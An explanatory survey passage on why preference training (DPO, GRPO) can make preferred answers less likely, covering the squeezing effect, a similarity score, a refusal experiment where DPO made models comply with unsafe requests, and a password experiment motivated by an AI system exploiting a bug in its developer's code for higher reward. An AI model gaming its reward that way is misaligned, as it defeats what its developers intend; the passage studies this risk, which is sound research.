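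To find where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland followed the preferred answer word by word and added up the log-probabilities of whichever token the model considered most likely at each position. This sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO, whereas ordinary finetuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers only from −130 to −90. The result fits the squeezing effect, though these most likely tokens need not form a sentence. The answers' likelihood also fell faster in models that had been finetuned longer before DPO. Ren and Sutherland's explanation is that long finetuning eventually makes the rejected answers less likely, so DPO then pushes down outputs that are already rare.

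They suggest that this could also explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO, since a more peaked distribution makes loops more likely. That is plausible, and their models did produce such text. But the same runs show that a model's answers can improve while likelihood falls. After four epochs of DPO, the standard Qwen1.5-1.8B model beat its pre-DPO version in 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 64% judged by Claude 3 Haiku.

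### Finetuning on both answers first

If pushing down unlikely answers causes the damage, making those answers more likely beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore added the rejected answers to the first stage, so the model learned to produce both answers before DPO separated them. DPO should be able to undo what the model learned from the rejected answers, because it gives a large weight to pairs the model can't tell apart.

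The curves moed as predicted. In the first stage, the log-probability of the preferred answers rose about as much as before, and that of the rejected answers rose much more. When DPO began, the summed log-probability of the most likely tokens dropped at first instead of rising, because the rejected answers were now among the model's most likely outputs and DPO was pushing their probability down. The log-probability of other responses then fell more slowly than in the standard procedure.

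To see whether the answers improved, they used Qwen1.5-1.8B to generate replies to 1,000 test questions from Anthropic-HH and had the two judges compare the methods. The table shows the share of comparisons the new method won.

| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Before DPO, the new method does slightly worse, as expected for a model trained on the bad answers. After DPO it wins, most clearly at four epochs, though on 1,000 questions its 0.52 win rate at two epochs, with Claude as the judge, is hard to distinguish from a tie. The comparisons left out degenerate replies, which Ren and Sutherland say were less common with the new method, so the results probably understate its advantage.

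They present the method partly as a way to isolate the harm done by squeezing, but it doesn't quite do that. The first stage now has twice as much text, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at answering this kind of question. A control that added the same number of other reasonable answers would help separate the two effects.

The bigger worry is that some rejected answers may be harmful. Ren and Sutherland justify the extra training on the ground that both answers to a question are often reasonably good, but in a safety dataset the rejected answer might be a working recipe for a poison. Finetuning on it teaches the model the recipe and relies on DPO to remove it. However, DPO's push fades once the gap between the two answers is wide enough, and pushing down one wording can leave the same content available in another. A win rate on general questions would not detect this. The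 method therefore suits datasets in which the rejected answers are merely worse, and developers would have to filter out harmful ones first.

### How preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

*Unintentional Unalignment* shows displacement in a much smaller setting. Razin and colleagues gave models a statement and asked whether they agreed, with answers one token long. They finetuned each model on the preferred tokens for one epoch and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten choices of prompt.

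| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | *Yes*, *yes* |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | *yes*, *Yeah* |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | *Maybe*, *No*, *Never* |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | *yes* |

The last row is harmless, though it looks the worst, because *Yes* lost its probability to other spellings of the same answer. The other rows are alarming, although some of the probability there also went to variants of the preferred token. For example, training a model to prefer *No* to *Never* made it output *Yes*. Earlier work had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on having many training examples or long answers, or on the finetuning before DPO. But these runs used one example with one-token answers, in models of up to 8 billion parameters,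 and the effect also appeared in base models that skipped the finetuning.

The explanation lies in the tokens' last-layer vectors. When training can change the prompt's features $h$, DPO moves them in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose that these vectors have just two components, where the first stands for agreement and the second for emphasis:

$$\textit{Yes} = (1, 0), \qquad \textit{No} = (-1, 0), \qquad \textit{Never} = (-2, 1)$$

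The difference between *No* and *Never* is $(1,-1)$. Both words express disagreement, but *Never* does so more strongly, so the difference points towards agreement. Adding it to $h$ changes the logit of *Yes* by +1, that of *No* by −1 and that of *Never* by −3. If their probabilities started at 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they become 0.46, 0.53 and 0.004. Adding it again brings *Yes* to 0.87 and *No* to 0.13. The loss improves at both steps because *No* becomes more likely relative to *Never*.

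This example freezes the last layer. Training that layer too would directly push up *No*, the preferred token, in proportion to the squared length of $h$. *No* would then fall only if changes in the features outweighed this push. With fixed features, only the direct push remains, so displacement can't happen.

### A score for pairs that are too similar

For answers longer than one token, the features at every position matter. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. (A hidden embedding is the feature vector that the model computes at one position.) Let $H^+$ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one. Then

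$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition on gradients above, but with features in place of gradients and the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the preferred answer will become less likely. In the exact formula, each pair of positions also has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. The score sets every coefficient to 1, which is crude, but Razin and colleagues defend it by reporting that the coefficients are mostly positive in practice.

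To test it, they scored every pair in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. Scoring takes one pass of the model over the data and no training. They then picked five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score exactly matched ranking them by how much likelihood the preferred answers lost, in all three models. The preferred answers became much less likely in the highest-scoring groups and more likely in the lowest. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final feature vectors, did not predict these changes.

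The score reflects the length of the rejected answer as well as similarity. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between features of different answers were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. Pairs with high scores often had longer rejected answers. Training on a longer rejected answer also pushes down more tokens, which could by itself make the preferred answer less likely. Razin and colleagues therefore divided by the lengths of the answers when they used the score to filter data.

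### Training to refuse, with the opposite result

They tried that filter on a safety problem. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses per unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a separate reward model broke ties. Each model then went through DPO on its own pairs. No part of the training was meant to make the models helpful, so the refusal rate should only have gone up.

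On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and it fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO was mostly training the models to prefer one refusal to another, as with *No* and *Never*. The preferred refusals lost probability, and the models began to comply with some requests that they had refused in both original responses.

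Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an ordinary finetuning loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised the rates less than filtering did. DPO on the benchmark's own human-labelled responses, which came from a varied set of models, caused no displacement.

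The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind of pair alone lowered refusal rates. In this experiment, a developer could have found those pairs from the judge's labels without computing a score. The score would be more useful where the answers have no such labels. Razin and colleagues have not shown that filtering helps there, and discarding 85% or more of the data could easily do more harm than the displacement. They also point out that DPO often works well in general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable and displacement is probably benign. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so almost any displacement does harm. This may be why several groups have seen DPO lower scores on reasoning benchmarks.

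### Where the two explanations part

Likelihood displacement is an observation and the squeezing effect is one proposed cause of it, so it is better to keep the terms separate. Luo and colleagues treat them as two names for one phenomenon. In the squeezing account, displacement comes from rejected answers that are already unlikely, while Razin and colleagues attribute it to rejected answers that resemble the preferred ones.

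The one-token runs are strong evidence against squeezing as the cause there. *No* was the most likely token before DPO, so by Ren and Sutherland's guarantee, pushing down *Never* should have raised its probability, and the direct upward push should have raised it further, but it fell. The refusal experiment also fits the squeezing account poorly, since the models had written both responses themselves, and a model's own samples are seldom in the improbable regions that concern Ren and Sutherland. This isn't decisive, because DPO can push an answer from a likely region into an unlikely one, where squeezing can then occur.

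The accounts also lead to opposite predictions about similarity. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when the two contexts are dissimilar. In Razin and colleagues' test, the preferred answers gained probability in the pairs scored as least similar and lost the most in those scored as most similar, though the lengths of the answers make this result harder to interpret.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues say it is difficult to describe which responses gain probability. Ren and Sutherland found that the most likely tokens gained probability while everything else they tracked lost it. Neither theory yet explains both this result and the results for single tokens. Ren and Sutherland regard the two analyses as compatible and leave the details to later work, which seems right for full networks, where training changes the features and the last layer at once. The condition on gradients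 is consistent with both analyses, since a rejected answer's gradient can be large because the answer is unlikely or because it is long, and can align with $g^+$ because the two answers are similar.

### When a fall is only to be expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From $r$ to $Q^*$* that the decline of the preferred answers should surprise nobody. Suppose that finetuning before DPO has succeeded completely, so that the reference model produces answers with the same probabilities as the preferred data. Averaged over those answers, DPO's implicit reward is then

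$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$$

Whatever DPO does, the average log-probability of answers sampled from the reference model can't rise above its starting value, because the drop equals a KL divergence, which is never negative. For example, if the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best answer becomes more likely, but the average still falls by about 0.05.

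Their experiments are consistent with this. When the model had first learned the preferred answers, the implicit rewards of both answers declined as the margin between them grew. Without that earlier stage, the average reward showed little trend, and the reward of the preferred answers stayed above its starting level.

The identity is correct, and it explains a small decline. In the idealised case the decline equals the KL divergence, so a large decline means that the model has moved a long way from the reference, which is a warning sign. The identity doesn't show which responses gained the lost probability. In the refusal experiment, most of the preferred responses were close to ordinary samples from the starting model, so some decline was nearly inevitable, but the identity didn't require the models to start complying. It also covers only an average, and it can't explain why preferred answers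 became less likely in base models that had never learned them. Rafailov and colleagues themselves note that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses" and that this could cause overfitting.

### Fresh pairs and the case for pushing down

If the trouble comes from rejected answers that the model would hardly ever write, training on its own current answers should help. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compare supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning and contrastive methods such as DPO in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They find that, in general, methods that either sample from the current model or use a negative gradient do better than methods that only raise the likelihood of good answers from a fixed dataset.

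They explain both advantages by describing the objective as mode-seeking. Maximum likelihood penalises a model for giving too little probability to anything in the data, so the model learns to spread probability over all of it. A mode-seeking objective, such as the KL divergence from the model to the desired distribution, penalises the model for producing outputs that are rare in the desired distribution. Suppose a model gives a good and a bad answer probabilities of 0.5 each, and the desired probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Maximum likelihood pushes the bad answer's logit down with a strength of 0.49, and the mode-seeking objective does so with a strength of 1.15, so the mode-seeking objective moves probability away from the bad answer more than twice as fast.

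The two findings are complementary. Pushing down an answer is useful when the model often gives it, because this spreads the answer's probability over the alternatives, as the dinner example showed. If the model never gives the answer, there is little probability to spread. Ren and Sutherland also see on-policy training as a way to avoid squeezing, though they suspect that this is only part of its benefit.

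But the refusal experiment shows that on-policy pairs are not sufficient. Its models wrote their own pairs and still became less safe, because the two answers in each pair were too similar. The pairs came only from the starting model, however. Pairs generated during training might have revealed the problem, since a model that begins to comply produces non-refusals for the judge to reject. How much the downward push contributes can also change during a run, as a later section discusses.

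### Changing the loss

Pal and colleagues proposed the most direct repair, DPO-Positive, in 2024. They were concerned with pairs that differ in a single token, such as two solutions to a sum with one wrong digit. After that digit both answers continue with the same token $t$. If the features are nearly the same as well, the upward and downward pushes change the logit of $t$ in proportion to

$$(p^-_t - 1) - (p^+_t - 1) = p^-_t - p^+_t$$

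where $p^+_t$ and $p^-_t$ are its probabilities in the preferred and rejected answers. A model usually predicts the continuation better after the right digit, so the result is negative, and training makes the rest of a correct solution less likely. DPO-Positive adds a penalty inside the sigmoid:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} - \lambda\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi(y^+)}\right)\right]\right)$$

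The penalty is zero unless the preferred answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Below that level, the push on the preferred answer is $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the push on the rejected one. With $\lambda = 50$, a value that Ren and Sutherland cite, a drop of 1 in the preferred answer's log-probability lowers the loss only if the rejected answer's log-probability drops by more than 51. This discourages lowering both answers together, but it doesn't control which other answers become more likely. Razin and colleagues also found that the number of edits separating two answers poorly predicted displacement outside Pal and colleagues' controlled settings.

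A gentler option is to add the finetuning term from the refusal experiment, $-\lambda\log\pi(y^+)$, to the ordinary loss. Razin and colleagues show that this term increases the rate at which the preferred answer's log-probability rises by $\lambda\lVert g^+\rVert^2$. It always helps, but it helps least when $g^+$ is short, which is when displacement is most likely.

Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) gives each answer its own destination instead. Its loss is

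$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \frac{c}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} + \frac{c}{2}\right)^2$$

for a constant $c$, so it asks the preferred answer to rise by a set amount and the rejected answer to fall by the same amount, and each term stops pushing when its answer arrives. A bounded loss is not enough by itself. Identity preference optimization (IPO) also has a finite goal, but the goal is a width for the gap, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement under IPO much as under DPO.

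The 2026 method of Luo and colleagues leaves the loss alone and changes the point at which training measures its gradient. Sharpness-aware minimization first moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it at the original position. This makes training more sensitive to curvature. In Luo and colleagues' analysis with fixed features, described earlier, each ordinary step multiplies the prediction error by $1-\eta\mu\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature and not a penalty weight. The new method changes this factor to

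$$1 - \eta\mu\,(\lambda + \tilde\rho\,\lambda^2)$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is a rescaled version of $\rho$. For the preferred answer, a positive $\tilde\rho$ makes the error shrink faster. For the rejected answer, where $\eta$ is negative, a positive $\tilde\rho$ makes the error grow faster and a negative one slows the growth. With $\eta\mu = -0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the error grows by 5% a step under ordinary training, 6.25% with $\tilde\rho = 0.5$ and 3.75% with $\tilde\rho = -0.5$. The rule is to give $\rho$ the same sign as the learning rate. Moving uphill on DPO's own loss does this automatically, because that loss contains the rejected answer's log-probability with its sign already reversed.

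The full method nearly doubles the computation needed for training, so Luo and colleagues shift only the last layer, which adds almost none. They tracked GPT-2 on a question-answering dataset and Pythia-2.8B on a summarisation dataset. In both, the method raised the likelihood of the preferred answers, slowed the fall in likelihood of the rejected ones and stopped the model's most confident responses from becoming more likely. They also report consistent benchmark improvements for Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT. The method can be combined with other variants of DPO.

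These results support the method more than the theory behind it. The derivation treats the preferred and rejected answers separately and keeps the features fixed. But with fixed features, one-token answers show no displacement once both pushes act together. The method may therefore work by damping large changes in general. Testing it on the refusal pairs would be informative because the damage there came from the similarity of the answers, which a correction for curvature does not remove.

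## Passwords that a model learned only from being penalised for them

In the cases so far, the model could already produce the text that training made less likely. It had learned TOFU's invented authors by ordinary finetuning, and most rejected answers in preference data are sentences it might have written anyway. But rejected text can also contain something new. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, imagines an AI system that finds a bug in its developer's code during training and exploits it for a higher reward. The developer can't fix the bug, so they give the episode the lowest possible reward and train on it. The system might then avoid the bug by memorising it, and what it memorised could appear in another context. To test whether this can happen, Roger penalised a small language model for passwords that it had no other way of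 learning.

### Three kinds of password

The model was Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters. Each password was a random string of 16 tokens from an alphabet of 26 and came after one of two prefixes, "regular" or "reverse".

| Passwords | Number | Training after "regular" | Training after "reverse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A new one each time | Pushed up | None |
| Useful-negative | 2,432 | Pushed down | Pushed up, in the last phase only |
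| Held-out-negative | 128 | Pushed down | None |

The experiment is about the held-out passwords, which Roger excluded only from the "reverse" training. Like the useful passwords, each appeared 60 times as an example of what not to write, but no example rewarded the model for writing a held-out password.

Training had three phases. Roger first finetuned the model on 8,192 random passwords after "regular", until it predicted them as well as it could without memorising, giving each token a probability of 1/26. He then froze the second half of the network and ran DPO on pairs of passwords after "regular", with a random password preferred and a penalised one rejected. In the last phase, he finetuned the model to write the useful passwords after "reverse", while continuing DPO and the training on random passwords.

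DPO raises the probability of preferred outputs as well as lowering that of rejected ones. Here the preferred outputs were random passwords that never recurred, so they carried no information about the penalised passwords. The model could only have learned about a held-out password from the penalties on it.

### A 13% improvement on guessing

After "reverse", the tokens of the held-out passwords became 13% more likely than chance (geometric mean over eight runs; t-test, $p < 0.0003$). Roger took each run's figure from the moment in the last phase when the held-out passwords were most likely, which biases it upwards. The same measure for random passwords stayed slightly below chance, so this bias can't explain the result.

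The effect is real but tiny. The probability of a typical token rose from 3.8% to 4.3%. Over 16 tokens, that makes a password about seven times as likely, but the odds of generating it are still roughly one in $6\times10^{21}$. The word "generate" in the title therefore overstates the result, because nobody could have obtained a held-out password by sampling from this model.

This state was also temporary. The probability of the held-out passwords rose above chance and then fell back, and Roger would like further work to find a set-up in which the model stays in this state.

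Training did little to oppose the effect, so 13% looks like a weak tendency. Guessing a useful password at random gives a loss of 52.1. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 2,560 penalised passwords would have a loss of 7.85, and one that left out the 128 held-out ones would have 7.80. Repeating everything the model was penalised for therefore gives almost the same loss as repeating only what it was later rewarded for. Most of a held-out password's contexts also never came up in the "reverse" training, since three or four tokens are usually enough to tell one password from the rest.

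### How a penalty can store what it penalises

To lower the DPO loss, the model had to distinguish penalised passwords from other random passwords. No general feature separated them, so it had to memorise something about the particular strings. After "regular", the model gives the next token of a penalised password an unusually low probability. Roger points out that a user who can see the logits could find the password by looking for a suspiciously unlikely token.

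For the model itself to write the password, the memory has to act with the opposite sign. Roger sketches a circuit that would do this, in which the network looks up the memorised token and the prefix determines whether that token's logit goes up or down. In symbols, the logits are

$$z_i = s\, m_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for the memorised token and 0 for the other 25, and $s$ is a multiplier that depends on the prefix. If $s = -5$ after "regular", the memorised token has a probability of 0.03%. If $s = +5$ after "reverse", the same memory gives it 86%.

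The circuit also shows how training on some passwords could release others. Differentiating the log-probability of a useful password's token $y$ with respect to the multiplier gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial s} = m_y - \sum_i p_i m_i = 1 - p_y$$

so every useful password that training pushes up after "reverse" also pushes $s$ up. The held-out passwords share that multiplier and rise too, although no update ever mentions them.

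If the gain was even across tokens, 13% corresponds to $s \approx 0.13$ in these terms, so the multiplier would barely have crossed zero. But the average would be the same if the model recalled one token in 27 with certainty and guessed all the others. This could happen because DPO only requires the probability of the whole password to fall. Training can achieve that by suppressing a few tokens very strongly, and the weight on the pair then shrinks before the model has stored the rest. Roger reports only the average, so we can't tell which happened.

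This is consistent with the one-step guarantee that a penalised token always loses probability, because the guarantee covers only the context that training updates, here the password after "regular". After "reverse", if the features are fixed, raising the probability of *q* as the next token of a useful password also makes *q* more likely after a held-out one, whether or not it belongs there. Over thousands of passwords these changes average out, so they don't favour the right token for any particular held-out password. To do that, the update has to change how the network uses its stored memories, which is impossible with fixed features.

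This is also why Roger froze the second half of the network while the model was memorising. If the memory sits in the last layer, it is nothing more than a set of low logits, and no later layer can reinterpret it. Freezing forced it into the earlier layers. Without the freeze the effect disappeared. (Roger writes "first half" in one sentence about the results, but his description of the method and a figure caption both have the second half.)

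A model has to represent a random password in order to avoid it, because only memory can distinguish one random string from another. This isn't true of every string. A model can learn to avoid an insult by making rude words less likely in general, without storing the insult. And even when a model has stored a string, it may be impossible to retrieve in any context other than the one where it was penalised.

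### Replies and out-of-context learning

Roger also published the experiment as a forum post, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*. One reader commented that the model seems to learn "these are the things to avoid saying", which could make it easier to refer to the whole group later. Another asked whether the circuit was meant literally. Roger wasn't confident that it was, since the circuit generalises perfectly and the real model doesn't. He replied that the multiplication makes sense for the useful passwords, but he found the slight spread to the held-out ones "weird" and suggested that it might just be leakage.

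A third commenter connected the result to research on out-of-context learning, in which a model answers a prompt using information that appeared in a training document but not in the prompt. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) studied this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained the model on questions about them. Separate documents defined the aliases, and each definition began with one of two random tags. Only the definitions with one of the tags agreed with the answers to the questions. The model learned to combine the true definitions with the questions, and when it later trained on new definitions alone, it made more use of those with the reliable tag.

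Roger agreed that his experiment used the same kind of technique, and said he had already seen the paper and had probably been influenced by it. On this reading, the last phase taught the model to use what it had stored from the penalised examples, and this generalised to passwords it had never practised on. This explains why the model could produce the held-out passwords, but it explains less well how the model learned them. Roger's result is new because his model learned the passwords only from training that made them less likely, whereas the alias definitions were learned through ordinary training, which makes a text more likely.

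Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), of the Center on Long-Term Risk, offer another description in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, suggesting that DPO created a "persona" that writes the passwords and that finetuning on some of them brought it out. This fits the direction of the effect but not its size. A persona whose defining trait was writing those passwords should produce a much larger effect than 13% above chance.

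### How far the result carries

Roger calls the experiment a "worst-case toy setting" and the worry behind it quite speculative. The effect appeared in only some of the Pythia models he tried, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters. It also required the two prefixes and appeared only when fewer than a quarter of the penalised passwords were held out. He expects freezing to be less necessary in much larger networks, but did not test this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the effect they studied grew with model size and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, which is some reason to think that a 160-million-parameter model understates the problem.

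He also distinguishes his result from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The chatbot could usually produce that content before safety training, so a jailbreak gets around the penalty but doesn't show that the model learned anything from it. The same applies to paraphrases that still elicit content after unlearning.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment, with passwords or anything more realistic, so the claim that a model can learn the content of text it is penalised for still rests on small-scale evidence from 2023. Some later work is relevant to parts of that claim.

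Roger's remark about reading secrets from low probabilities has the best support. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker could identify responses from a model's preference data. For rejected responses, the attack looked for text whose probability had dropped unusually far below its probability under a reference model. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random training response above a random outside one, so 0.5 is guessing. On Stack Exchange answers, the attack scored 0.76 against Mistral-7B after DPO. The penalty therefore leaves a detectable trace in realistic data, but an attacker must already have the text to check for it. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports that a classifier could recognise models that had been through NPO from their responses with over 97% accuracy, even on unrelated questions. The classifier can detect that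 a model has unlearned something, but it doesn't identify what was unlearned.

There is less support for Roger's expectation that long runs of reinforcement learning would give the same result as DPO, which he based on the argument that the two methods implicitly optimise the same objective. After PPO, Feng and colleagues' attack on rejected responses scored only 0.52. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found a similar contrast for text that training favoured. IPO, a close relative of DPO, made Gemma models memorise 18% to 20% of the examples in one dataset, while reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same examples led to 0.9%, though in a different model. This is probably because the preference data in this kind of reinforcement learning trains only the reward model, which passes on a single number per response, far too little information to convey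 a password.

These comparisons don't quite cover Roger's own example, in which the AI system writes the exploit itself, so the penalised text does enter its updates directly. But a system that learns only from its own samples would not normally see the same failure 60 times. Developers would come much closer to Roger's conditions if they saved the worst failures and replayed them, as he supposes they might. He advises keeping sensitive information out of such examples or showing that the effect is very unlikely to occur. The first is easy unless the secret is itself what the model must learn to avoid, as it is with the bug.

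A similar-sounding result in *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) has a different cause. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model finetuned on insecure code labelled "DO NOT USE" wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its test outputs, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before any finetuning. But this was ordinary next-token training, which raises the probability of everything in the text, including the warning, and every output from the model trained with warnings contained one. Roger's model learned its passwords only from being penalised for them.

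## Reinforcement learning in which penalising wrong answers holds back right ones

Reinforcement learning mostly penalises answers that the model has just written itself, unlike Roger's passwords, which came from outside. Such answers are seldom as improbable as the rejected text in a fixed preference dataset, so pushing them down should be safer. However, a wrong answer to a maths problem often contains a lot of correct work, and GRPO, a widely used method for training models to reason, penalises that work along with the mistakes. Right answers that share the work can then gain less probability than they should, or lose some.

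### One advantage for the whole answer

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers and scores them, usually with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $m$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantages of the two right answers add up to 3.46, and those of the six wrong ones add up to −3.46. The totals cancel in any group with both right and wrong answers, so a lone wrong answer among seven right ones has an advantage of −2.65. A group in which all the answers are right, or all are wrong, provides no training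 signal.

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so if a solution goes wrong only in its last line, training pushes down its correct opening along with the mistake. Suppose two of eight answers are right, with an advantage of $+1.73$ each, and six are wrong, with about $-0.58$ each. If all eight start with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel and do no harm. If both right answers and only three of the wrong ones share an opening, that opening gets $3.46 - 1.73 = +1.73$ overall and becomes more likely.

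When the right answers take the same correct step in different words, nothing offsets the penalty on that step in the wrong answer's context. The penalty also pushes down on the right answers, through whatever features the contexts share. With enough samples, a step that leads to right answers more often than average would still become more likely overall, but eight answers give a very noisy estimate of how often it does.

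### Right answers that hardly gain

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how much these penalties hold back right answers. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from the AIME, a harder competition. For each question, they sampled eight answers and kept the question if the answers included both right and wrong ones. They then made a single GRPO update from the original parameters and recorded the average change in the log-probability of the right answers.

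In the DeepSeek model, the right answers to a significant portion of the questions became less likely. In the two Qwen models, many right answers became only slightly more likely. When the researchers set the negative advantages to zero, the probability of right answers rose much more, several times as much on many of the worst-affected questions. They call the problem lazy likelihood displacement, and define it as either a fall in the probability of right answers or a rise smaller than a small constant. Displacement in preference training requires a fall, so this definition is broader, and the number of questions it covers depends on the constant chosen.

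The balance between the two sides of a group makes the cost easy to write down. Let $\bar g^+$ be the average gradient of the right answers' log-probabilities and $\bar g^-$ that of the wrong ones. After one small, plain gradient step, the average log-probability of the right answers changes in proportion to

$$\lVert \bar g^+\rVert^2 - \langle \bar g^+, \bar g^-\rangle$$

which is the condition for DPO again, with averages in place of a single pair. Without the penalties only the first term remains, so the second is the price of penalising wrong answers. It can also be a benefit, if the two gradients point in opposing directions. On some questions, the right answers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did gain more with the penalties than without them.

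A small rise in the likelihood of the sampled right answers isn't necessarily a failure, because the model might be learning to solve the problem in other ways. Single updates without the penalties usually raised that likelihood more, but removing the penalties for a full training run lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five maths benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8.

GRPO is close to on-policy, so this result, like the refusal experiment, shows that training on a model's own answers is not enough to prevent displacement.

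### The tokens that do the damage

The questions with the smallest gains mostly had answers marked wrong that were almost right, or right but in the wrong format. In one case, the DeepSeek model reached the correct answer, 770, several times but scored zero because it kept checking its work until it hit the length limit.

To find out which tokens mattered, Deng and colleagues gave each token $k'$ in a wrong answer a score, summed over all the tokens $k$ in the right answers:

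$$s_{k'} = \sum_k \langle e_k - p_k,\; e_{k'} - p_{k'}\rangle\,\langle h_k, h_{k'}\rangle$$

Here $e$ marks the token that came next, $p$ is the model's prediction and $h$ is the feature vector. Each term is an inner product of two last-layer gradients. If the features are fixed, the score therefore measures exactly how fast a small penalty on that token lowers the log-probability of the right answers. The CHES score that Razin and colleagues used for DPO sets the first factor to 1. Keeping this factor gives routine words little weight, because it is close to zero wherever the model was sure of the next token.

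One question was how many of the primes below 30 are odd. The model's wrong answer listed the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. The tokens with high scores included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the correct part of the reasoning, so penalising this answer mostly discourages the right method.

The paper's remedy, named after this score (negative token hidden reward, or NTHR), weakens the penalty on tokens whose scores exceed a threshold. To set the threshold, the method scores the tokens of the right answers in the same way, averages the scores within each answer and takes the lowest average. It multiplies the advantage of each token above the threshold by $2\,|0.5-p|$, where $p$ is now the share of right answers in the group. This halves the penalty when two of eight answers are right and removes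 it when four are.

In the single-update test, removing the penalty from the selected tokens made the right answers gain more on every question in all three models. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. The table gives average scores on the five benchmarks (AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench) after full training runs.

| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
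|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

Every comparison shows a gain, but the gains depend on few questions. The largest, for Qwen2.5-3B, comes from AMC, where the model solved five more of the 40 problems. Its scores on MATH500 and OlympiadBench fell. Most of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH comes from solving one more AIME problem.

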